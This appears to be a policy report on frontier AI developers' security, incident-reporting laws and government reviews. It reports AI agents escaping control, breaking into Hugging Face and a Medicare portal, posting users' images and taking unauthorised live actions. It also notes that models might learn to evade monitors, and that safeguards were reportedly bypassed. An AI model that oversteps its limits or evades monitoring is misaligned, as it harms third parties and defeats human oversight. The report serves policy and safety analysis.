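In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, also scored the written safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. The security of model weights is only one part of the measures for reducing risk, so the total score doesn't measure how secure a company is.

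The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, asks a panel of independent experts to grade developers for its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, including Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, received a D or a D-minus. The panel used public material and companies' answers to a questionnaire. It graded six areas, including governance and information sharing, but none was devoted to protecting model weights.

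Both exercises are useful for comparing what companies promise, and their methods are more open than those behind the Financial Times ratings because readers can look up the documents and dispute the grades. But they are poor evidence of how secure a company is. When Anthropic removed the detailed lists of required controls from its policy in February 2026, a grader could fairly have lowered its score even if every control stayed in place. A company could also raise its score by publishing a better plan before carrying out any of it.

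## Incident reporting: the rules and the record so far

A record of past incidents would be better evidence of a company's security than a published policy, which describes what the company plans to do. By December 2026, the European Union and California required AI developers to report some serious incidents, and New York's requirement was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The rules differ most over stolen model weights. The EU expects a report within days, while the two states generally require one only if the theft leads to death or injury.

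### The federal duty that ended in 2025

The first US reporting duty concerned how companies protected their AI models rather than security incidents. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect regular reports from companies developing the most powerful models. The duty initially applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. Companies had to report who owned and held the model weights, how they protected the weights physically and digitally, and how the models had performed in safety tests. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence.

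In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed making these reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the proposed rule never took effect. The reports could have shown officials which companies had weak security before a theft happened, though they would have relied on the companies' own descriptions. The order set no deadline for reporting a theft.

### Three sets of rules

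The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets specific deadlines for these reports. Companies don't have to sign the Code, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they can show compliance with the Act in other ways. Meta declined to sign in 2025, but the Act still requires it to report serious incidents.

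In the United States, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) (SB 53) created the duty to report "critical safety incidents". New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act defines the term the same way. The details below come from the amending bill printed by the New York State Senate (2026), and the EU threshold and fines come from the AI Act.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
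|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who must report | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 training operations; the Code's deadlines apply to its signatories | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | As in California, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York; academic research exempt |
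| What counts | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cyber breaches, deaths, and serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breaches of fundamental rights law | Weight theft or loss of control that causes death or injury; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | As in California |
| Does weight theft count without physical harm? | Yes, under the Code | Generally no | Generally no |
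| Deadline for the first report | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cyber breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other harm | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Recipient | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority, such as the police, in urgent cases | An office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority in urgent cases |
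| What the public sees | The Code requires no publication of incident reports | Anonymised yearly totals from 1 January 2027 | Anonymised yearly totals from 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The two state laws define "catastrophic harm" so narrowly that very few incidents would qualify. A single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control.

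The two states require every frontier developer to report, but their penalties for not reporting apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates. A smaller company that trained a frontier model and did not report an incident would break the law but face no fine under these provisions. For the companies California can fine, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, so damage to their reputations may be a stronger deterrent.

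The deadlines also start at different points. California counts from the day a developer discovers the incident, while New York counts from the day the developer either concludes that an incident has happened or knows enough to reasonably believe so. New York's rule makes it harder to delay reporting by putting off a formal conclusion. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* suggests that companies may build their procedures around New York's shorter deadline, but a shorter deadline won't produce more reports if the definition excludes most incidents.

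An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act counted theft of model weights, or unauthorised access to them, as a safety incident, according to PYMNTS. JD Supra adds that the event had to provide evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but the harm didn't need to have happened. The governor signed a narrower version on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the change as bringing the law closer to California's. Matching definitions make compliance easier for companies that operate in both states, but the change also removed the only reporting duty in either state that would clearly have covered a theft with no immediate victims.

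### One theft under all three rules

Suppose someone copies a frontier model's weights on 1 March 2027, when all three sets of rules are in force. Nobody is hurt, and the developer finds out on 8 March.

If the developer has signed the EU Code, it must send the AI Office a first report by 13 March. The report must give the dates, harm, chain of events, model involved and company's response, as far as the company knows them, but the root cause analysis can come later. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. It is hard to tell when a theft of weights is resolved because nobody can recall the stolen copy, so the developer and the AI Office might have to agree on an end point.

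It is somewhat unclear whether EU law requires developers to report stolen weights. Where the AI Act defines a term, its definition overrides the Code, and its definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment, but does not mention stolen weights. A developer that still has its own copy of the weights might argue that the theft caused none of these harms. The argument would be weak for a company that had signed the Code, which expressly gives five days to report the exfiltration of weights, but stronger for one that hadn't. *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, a commentary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, also notes that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear.

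In California and New York, the developer would not have to report the theft. The 24-hour rule wouldn't require a report either, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. If the thief later used the model in a way that killed someone, the developer would have 15 days to report it to California and 72 hours to report it to New York. But the developer would first have to discover that the death was connected to its model, which by then would be running on someone else's servers.

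There might be an exception if the model had copied itself out. It would then have evaded its developer's control, and the event could count as catastrophic if the loss of property exceeded $1 billion. Both laws count intangible property but exclude any fall in the value of a company's shares. A court would have to decide whether a developer that still has the original model has lost property worth that much.

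SB 53's whistleblower protections use a broader definition, under which weight theft also counts if it causes damage to or loss of property. That definition helps determine which employees are protected, but it doesn't widen what the company must report. An employee who told the state attorney general about the theft would be protected if their job involved managing such risks and they had reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or that the company had broken the law.

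Other laws might still require the company to disclose the theft. A company listed on a US stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident to investors within four business days of deciding that it is material, and the theft of a leading model probably would be. A private company has no such duty, and laws on personal data wouldn't apply if the thief took only model weights.

California's narrow definition keeps a small state office from having to sort through hundreds of minor reports. That is a good reason to leave out failed attacks and brief outages, but not successful thefts of model weights, because such thefts are rare and governments could respond to them best before anyone has used the stolen model to cause harm.

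### The October 2026 federal practices

Since October 2026, the US government has offered developers a voluntary way to report incidents that the state laws don't cover. The NSA's *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance* lists *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, dated 16 October, which the NSA wrote with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the cybersecurity agency CISA.

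The guidance covers control incidents, in which an agent oversteps its operator's limits without being instructed to. According to National Law Review, it also defines a "near-miss" as an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. An agent's attempt to copy its own weights might count as a near-miss if a network block stopped it. Theft of the weights by a person would fall outside both definitions.

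The ten practices follow an incident from preparation to reporting:

| Stage | Practice | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls | Minimum access for agents, single-use machines, a monitored gateway to approved sites |
| Prepare | 2. Get staff and the organisation ready | Drills, severity scores, a risk assessment that leaders accept before a run starts |
| Detect | 3. Watch for unexpected activity | Monitoring of agents' reasoning, their machines and the network; decoys that reveal escaped agents |
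| Detect | 4. Test and protect the monitors | Simulated attacks on monitors, logs that agents can't change |
| Respond | 5. Keep and analyse evidence | Saved weights and logs, human checks of key facts, checks by models from a different family |
| Respond | 6. Stop the activity | Automatic shutdown, a pause for similar agents, cancelled credentials |
| Recover | 7. Confirm containment before restarting | Systems rebuilt from verified copies, a replay of the incident against the new controls |
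| Report | 8. Work with affected parties | Notice to everyone whose systems the agent compromised, with timelines and transcripts |
| Report | 9. Tell the government | Reports required by law, then voluntary reports on control incidents and near-misses |
| Report | 10. Inform the public | Published information about the incident, independent forensic audits |

Several of these practices address known failures at OpenAI. Practice 7 calls for checking that the monitors, network limits and shutdown tools work before tests restart. OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet a day after the company restarted its tests in July. Practice 6 calls for automatic shutdown, which was missing when an agent escaped in September.

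For incidents during training, the agencies also recommend recovering in a way that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect later. For example, if a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor catches it, the model might learn to evade the monitor.

The advice to keep detailed evidence can conflict with privacy. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile evidence-keeping with their data-retention policies before an incident. OpenAI faced this conflict when it couldn't warn the ChatGPT users whose images its agents had posted online.

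The practices are voluntary because the agencies issued them as guidance, not as binding regulation. The document states that it is not legal or compliance advice. Legal duties to report cyber incidents still apply, but a developer can choose whether to send the agencies its account of a control incident or near-miss. National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct in lawsuits and contracts. That is plausible, since a court needs some standard for judging whether a developer was careless, but a court would apply the benchmark only after someone had sued.

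California and New York can each accept a federal reporting standard in place of their own, even one in a guidance document, if it is at least substantially equivalent to the state's rule. The October practices seem unlikely to qualify while sharing incidents with the agencies remains optional.

### Sharing among developers

Companies can also warn one another. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members then included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to frontier AI. This could help companies deal with resellers and scammers who switch to another developer's model after being banned. A developer may also tell competitors about an unfixed weakness sooner than it would tell the public.

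The agreement depends on each company's willingness to admit a problem to its rivals. It also leaves out the operators of sites that agents may break into, such as Hugging Face and government websites. Because members share information confidentially, outsiders can't tell how often they do so or whether it has prevented an attack.

There is better evidence that public disclosure is useful. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, Anthropic searched its own records and found three incidents it had missed. A confidential warning might have led to the same search, but it would have reached fewer companies.

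### The Medicare case

In June 2026, OpenAI's agents accessed the Medicare statistics portal, a website with data on Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered the access in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September. The case came before a public inquiry in October.

OpenAI took at least a month, and perhaps as long as three, to discover the access, and then between 10 and 40 days to tell the government, depending on when in August it made the discovery. It may reasonably have spent some of that time checking what the agents had done, but a company can send a short first warning before it finishes investigating.

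A reporting deadline could have shortened only the time OpenAI took to report the incident after discovering it. Better monitoring would have helped more, because OpenAI didn't know at first that there was anything to report. A strict deadline might even discourage a company from looking through its old logs, since every discovery would create a new duty to report.

None of the three sets of rules would clearly have required OpenAI to tell Australia. Under the EU Code, developers report to European authorities, and OpenAI would have had to report only if the access counted as a serious incident. The state laws would have required a report only if the incident involved death, injury, catastrophic harm or a kind of deception covered by those laws. Those reports go to state offices or, in urgent cases, to an authority such as the police. California may pass reports on to its own agencies or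 the federal government, but SB 53 does not require anyone to inform the victim.

Under the October practices, developers should notify every party whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, even if that party wasn't the final target. The practices would have covered the gap better than the binding rules, but they are voluntary, and the agencies published them five weeks after OpenAI notified Australia.

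### The record under the new laws

No official count of incident reports was public by early December 2026, so it was unclear whether developers had filed many or none. California doesn't have to publish its first totals until 2027, and SB 53 exempts individual reports from the state's public records law. The EU Code requires signatories to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports when needed to manage risk, but has no similar requirement for incident reports.

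One reason for this secrecy is that an incident report can describe a weakness the company hasn't fixed. Another is that a developer may give officials more detail if competitors can't read it. The European Commission has stated that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, which questions whether that principle will hold in practice. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling whether a developer has complied.

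The alleged breaches that have become public involve safety promises and public statements, because outsiders can read these. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a US watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the company hadn't put in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, which it believed this model lacked. The dispute was about the wording of OpenAI's own framework, so a law that holds companies to what they have written gives them a reason to keep their promises vague.

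California's lawsuit against OpenAI in November is the most serious public enforcement action so far. SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report most of the more than 80 losses of control cited in the complaint, because the law covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI could therefore have followed the reporting rule while publicly disclosing only 27 of them.

SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. This might apply to some of the 80 cases, but only if the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. The developer judges this first, and if it decides a case falls short, the state may never hear of it unless an employee, victim or investigator comes forward.

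The European rules have an even shorter record of enforcement. The Commission gained its powers to demand information, access models and order recalls on 2 August 2026. Four months later, no developer was publicly known to have been fined for failing to report an incident. The Hugging Face breach in July would be a natural case for the Commission to examine, since the Code covers cyberattacks and gives developers five days to report them. OpenAI's public statement that month doesn't show whether the company also sent the AI Office a report.

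Congress may add a national reporting duty. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reported that Representative Lori Trahan was redrafting the FRONTIER Act to expand safety incident reporting and override only state AI laws that are less strict. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for mandatory reporting. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, have signalled that they will then examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

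### What the counts could show

Until official totals appear, any count has to rely on company disclosures and news reports. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects news articles and uses AI to label the events in them. The OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* labels Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report as a "hazard" because no harm had yet happened. Companies that publish their concerns can therefore end up with more entries in the monitor than companies that don't.

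Official reports could be better evidence if they used the same definitions and recorded the same facts. Reports under the EU Code should give the start and end dates of an incident, its causes, the harm and the response. California's reporting form only has to cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. Neither has to include the date of discovery, which would let officials measure how long incidents go unnoticed. Reports would also be more useful if they recorded whether the developer or an outsider noticed first, and how many hours the agents had been running, since a company that runs ten times as many agents would probably have more incidents.

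Some work on common standards has begun. The European Commission (2025) aims to align its draft guidance on a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems with the OECD's reporting framework where possible. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws lessons for the United States from nine safety-critical industries. It covers harm caused by AI systems but not attacks on them by outsiders, so a reporting system based on it would need a separate category for stolen model weights.

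Rising totals won't necessarily mean that security is getting worse. A developer might have 100 control incidents one year and notice 20, then have 50 the next year and notice 40 because its monitoring has improved. Its reported total would double although the real number had halved. OpenAI's search of its old logs could also raise later totals, because an incident from June may enter the record in October. Counting incidents by the date they happened would avoid some of this confusion, but recent months would look safer than they were until the developer had finished searching.

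Very low totals may be just as misleading. California's first report could show no critical safety incidents even if someone had stolen a leading model's weights, as long as nobody was hurt or the developer hadn't noticed. Adding the anonymised totals from California and New York could also count the same event twice.

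## Government standards, reviews and restrictions

Reporting rules apply after an incident, but governments have also tried to influence what developers do beforehand by reviewing models before release, restricting who may use them and setting security standards. The official texts specify who has to do what and by when, but no government has published a measurement of whether model weights have become harder to steal.

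| Measure | Does it bind developers? | Whom it covers | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US review framework, June to August 2026 | No, though officials have other ways to apply pressure | Developers of the most capable closed models, according to press reports | The hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview |
| US export-licence letter, June 2026 | Yes, until the government withdrew it on 30 June | Anthropic, for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A reported way round the models' safeguards, and fear of use by foreign military intelligence |
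| White House Accord, September 2026 | No | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI | Public fears about AI, after a summer of hacking incidents |
| EU AI Act | Yes, but the Code of Practice is optional | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Concern about large-scale harm, before the incidents of 2026 |
| Testing by the UK AI Security Institute | No | Developers that agree to it | Fear of misuse and loss of control |
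| UK code of practice for AI cyber security | No | Organisations that build or run AI systems | Attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with training data |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Yes | Frontier developers | Fear of catastrophic harm |
| China's rules on generative AI | Yes | Companies offering such services to the public in China | Mainly fear of harmful or politically unwelcome content |

### A review before release

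President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) traces the order to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview that April. The order, published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified test and a voluntary framework. The test would measure how well AI models can attack software, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could give the government access to those models for up to 30 days.

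Those 30 days come before the developer shares the model with "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. Some summaries wrongly suggest that they come right before the public release. A developer that uses the full period and then gives its partners a few weeks with the model could wait two months before selling it to everyone else.

The order binds only federal agencies, which must strengthen their own systems and set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. It does not require developers to protect their models' weights. It lists confidentiality, cybersecurity and protection against insiders only as conditions on the government's access to models. These conditions are sensible because each organisation with access to an unreleased model is another possible source of a leak, as Anthropic's experience with its vendors showed in April.

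The order also states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. Just Security argued that the president could not have created a licensing scheme by order anyway, because it would need authority from an existing or new statute. But the law firm Wilson Sonsini pointed out that the disclaimer doesn't mention export controls, which Congress authorised long ago. The government used them ten days after the president signed the order.

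### The letter that took Fable 5 offline

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it would need a licence before giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on a copy of the letter.

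The government did not publish the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted. But *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), which Rep. Liccardo's office posted on the House website, confirms the licence requirement and cites the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as its legal basis.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, even though the order was about foreigners.

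Earlier US policy had focused on model weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department began controlling the models themselves and remote access to them in June 2026. This restricts who may use a model as well as where a company may send its weights. Neither kind of control does much to prevent theft, because both depend on people applying for licences.

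Reports differ on the reasons. Bloomberg wrote that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters, which also saw the letter, reported in the Miami Herald (2026) that he cited a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models. Both can be right if the letter named the risk without giving evidence for it. Mayer Brown, citing public reporting, adds that a US company had warned officials about a way to bypass the safeguards on the models' cyber functions.

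In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, answered questions in Congress about the letter. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would not confirm whether Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He also said that, unlike licence applications, such letters don't need sign-off from other departments. That lets the government act within days, which is useful in an emergency, but removes a check on mistaken decisions.

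The letter's legal basis looks weak. One of the two provisions it cites concerns military intelligence in particular countries, but the licence requirement covered foreign persons anywhere. Mayer Brown also points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. Congress has been considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give the department power to control such use, which suggests that the department may not have that power now. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, but because the government has withdrawn the controls, a court may never decide whether the letter was lawful.

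Lutnick began withdrawing the controls on 26 June, when he allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to roughly 100 approved organisations, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and customers could use Fable 5 again the next day. The controls had lasted 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

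Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models, according to the second letter, as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that the company also promised closer cooperation on testing before release. Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to judge the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Without one, a developer and an official can reasonably disagree about whether the same flaw justifies withdrawing a model.

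It is unclear how much safer the models were when they became available again. In the statement quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick referred to the risks "now presented" by the models, which implies that something had changed, but he didn't say what.

### How voluntary the reviews are

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it announced a limited preview for a small group of partners instead. It did so at the government's request, without needing a letter. The Center for American Progress cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had since approved a broad release.

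The Center, a progressive think tank, calls this licensing in all but name. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same conclusion. Their best evidence is Kessler's statement to Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the June order.

Still, the order contains no penalty for a developer that refuses, and the government has used its export powers this way against only one company. A developer that sued might well win, but a court case can take much longer than a model stays at the frontier. Cooperating for a few weeks would therefore probably hurt the developer less than a successful lawsuit.

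Officials finished the review framework in early August and declined to publish it. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from leaks. According to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, the White House discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic, and Politico's sources said it would apply only to the top models of US developers. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) says that the government hosts the models in secure environments and limits developers' own employees' use of them during the 30-day review. This is a partisan outlet's retelling of an Axios report, and is too weak a source to rely on for these details. If they are accurate, the review also reduces the number of people who could leak or misuse a new model in its first month.

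The Blaze also reports that open-source models are exempt. クラウド Watch, a Japanese trade publication, reports the same in the headline of *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026), and calls the exemption a strange place to draw the line. It is strange from a security point of view because a developer can withdraw a closed model if a review comes too late, as Anthropic did, but nobody can withdraw weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The exemption would make more sense if officials thought that open models were still too weak to qualify for review.

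Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, October) which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question affects Britain directly, because its AI Security Institute relies on developers for early access to American models. Conner also wrote the Center's article, so the two articles are not independent.

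Secrecy also makes the framework hard to oversee. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) notes that the order doesn't require even an unclassified summary for Congress, and that a developer's own staff might not learn how their model scored unless they have security clearance. In late August, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA's deputy director had not said which companies were taking part. A week later, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies over the framework.

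Some secrecy is justified, since a published test would tell attackers what the government can't detect. But *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that export rules have for decades set public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Developers could therefore know when a review applies without anyone learning how to pass it. Semafor's columnist is less worried, because he thinks nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe and the reviews are mainly valuable for an early look at what is coming. That early look would be useful, but it is a much smaller benefit than the word "review" suggests.

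### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies agreed to four layers of protection: internal controls on their models, a team that checks whether the controls work, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that reviews the findings. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems.

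Trump called the Accord "morally binding", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. It is legally voluntary, though its text leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law. AP observed that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. A public promise may still have some indirect legal force. California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety, and a company that announced controls it didn't have could face a similar claim.

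The companies met officials on 3 December and agreed on dates, which CNA (2026) lists from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company should have formed its internal team, hired an external auditor and announced a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and the board committee should aim to have met.

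This timing is awkward because the auditors are due to start a month before the standards they would need to apply. The standards are also internal, so the six companies could each write different ones, and a good result at one might not mean the same thing at another.

The milestones cover what models do, which is understandable after the breach of Hugging Face, but none mentions the theft of weights. A company could meet every deadline and still be unable to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing its model weights. Amazon and Microsoft have not signed, although their data centres hold copies of Claude's weights.

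A federal report on AI's risks and opportunities should follow soon afterwards. The president announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials on 4 October and gave it 120 days to produce the report, so it is due at the start of February.

### Bills in Congress, and the controls on chips

The American AI Security Act would replace the voluntary review with a compulsory one. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 18 September, according to Mills. Developers of the most powerful models would have to give the NSA full access before release, so that it could test whether the models help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. These details are less certain than those of the executive order because Mills writes for Auton AI News, a minor site.

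The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would also require independent audits and security testing of frontier systems, according to De Mooy. Lau and colleagues report that the reworked FRONTIER Act would add audits for companies whose AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. None of these bills is law yet. Any that Congress hasn't passed when its new members take their seats in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

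Chip restrictions are already binding, and they can still matter after a theft because stolen weights are useless without the hardware to run them. Lau and colleagues report that on 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips through data centres in other countries. But running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so such rules would probably limit how widely a thief could use stolen weights but not prevent their use entirely. Yet by May, the department had also approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by then.

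### The European Union's security duty

The EU's AI Act includes a binding rule on protecting models from theft. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The Act leaves "adequate" largely undefined, and the Code of Practice is meant to specify what it requires of companies that sign the Code.

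A signatory to the Code must set a "security goal" that names the attackers it intends to withstand, including insiders and non-state outsiders. To meet this goal, the company should keep a register of every device that holds the model's weights, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, restrict and review the software that can access them, screen staff with access, and guard against a model copying itself to outside systems. It may use other measures if they achieve the same thing.

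A March 2025 draft of the Code named RAND's SL3 as the minimum. The final version let each company define its own security goal, which made the Code easier to sign but harder to enforce. Anthropic, for example, has signed it but excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers its security standard is meant to stop. The company could argue that it covers insiders because the standard includes ordinary ones, but an official could answer that the insiders who matter are the staff with lasting access to the weights.

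The Code also does not require these security measures for any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. This is reasonable, since a thief would gain little from the weaker model, but it means the requirement covers fewer models whenever somebody releases a more capable open-weight model.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can ask a provider for documents about its security, but must state the purpose of the request, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect or misleading answers. The company still writes the answers, but the threat of a fine makes them better evidence than a blog post. If documents aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. Using a model reveals how it behaves but very little about who could copy its weights, so the Commission depends heavily on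 developers for that information. The Act also protects trade secrets, which keeps most of the answers from the public.

### Britain and China

Britain relies on expert testing and voluntary cooperation. The government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute tests leading models, often before release, for dangerous abilities and weaknesses in their safeguards. No law obliges a developer to take part or to act on the results. The tests can still find problems a developer has missed, as when Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of them in 2026. But the institute mainly examines models, and a strong result does not show how well the developer protects the file containing the model's weights.

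The UK published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal, including tracking and protecting assets, securing suppliers and monitoring the system's behaviour. The European standards body ETSI based a technical specification on the code a few months later. The code is voluntary and is meant as much for a hospital buying a chatbot as for a frontier developer. It is a sensible baseline, roughly in line with what RAND expects at its lower security levels, but it was not designed to stop a foreign intelligence service.

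China's rules are binding on companies but mostly address risks other than security incidents. Since August 2023, providers of public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The assessment covers what a model says as well as how the company protects its systems and data. China's general cybersecurity law also applies to AI developers, as it does to other network operators.

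### Audits of weight security

American states have begun to require AI developers to do more than describe their security. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. A year before signing it, the governor vetoed SB 1047, which would also have required yearly outside audits. Illinois has gone further than California. Mills reports that in July 2026 it enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires third-party audits and, from 1 January 2027, disclosures.

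What an audit is worth depends on what the auditor checks. The easiest kind compares a company's documents with its own policy, and a company with a vague policy will pass. A design review goes further and asks whether the controls would work if everyone used them properly. Both the early outside review of Anthropic's ASL-3 controls and NCC Group's study of Amazon's cloud were of this kind. The hardest kind tests whether the controls worked in practice over several months. For model weights, it might look like this:

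| What the auditor asks | What the auditor needs to see | A useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the copies? | A register of every server, backup and partner site that holds weights | Search for copies that are missing from the register |
| Who can reach them? | A list of people, programs and AI agents with access, and the contracts with cloud hosts | Start with an ordinary employee's account and try to get closer to the weights |
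| Do approvals work? | Records of requests and of actual access | Match every access to an approval, then submit a request with a poor reason |
| Could the file leave? | The limits on outgoing data, and how engineers set them | Try to send out a harmless file of the same size |
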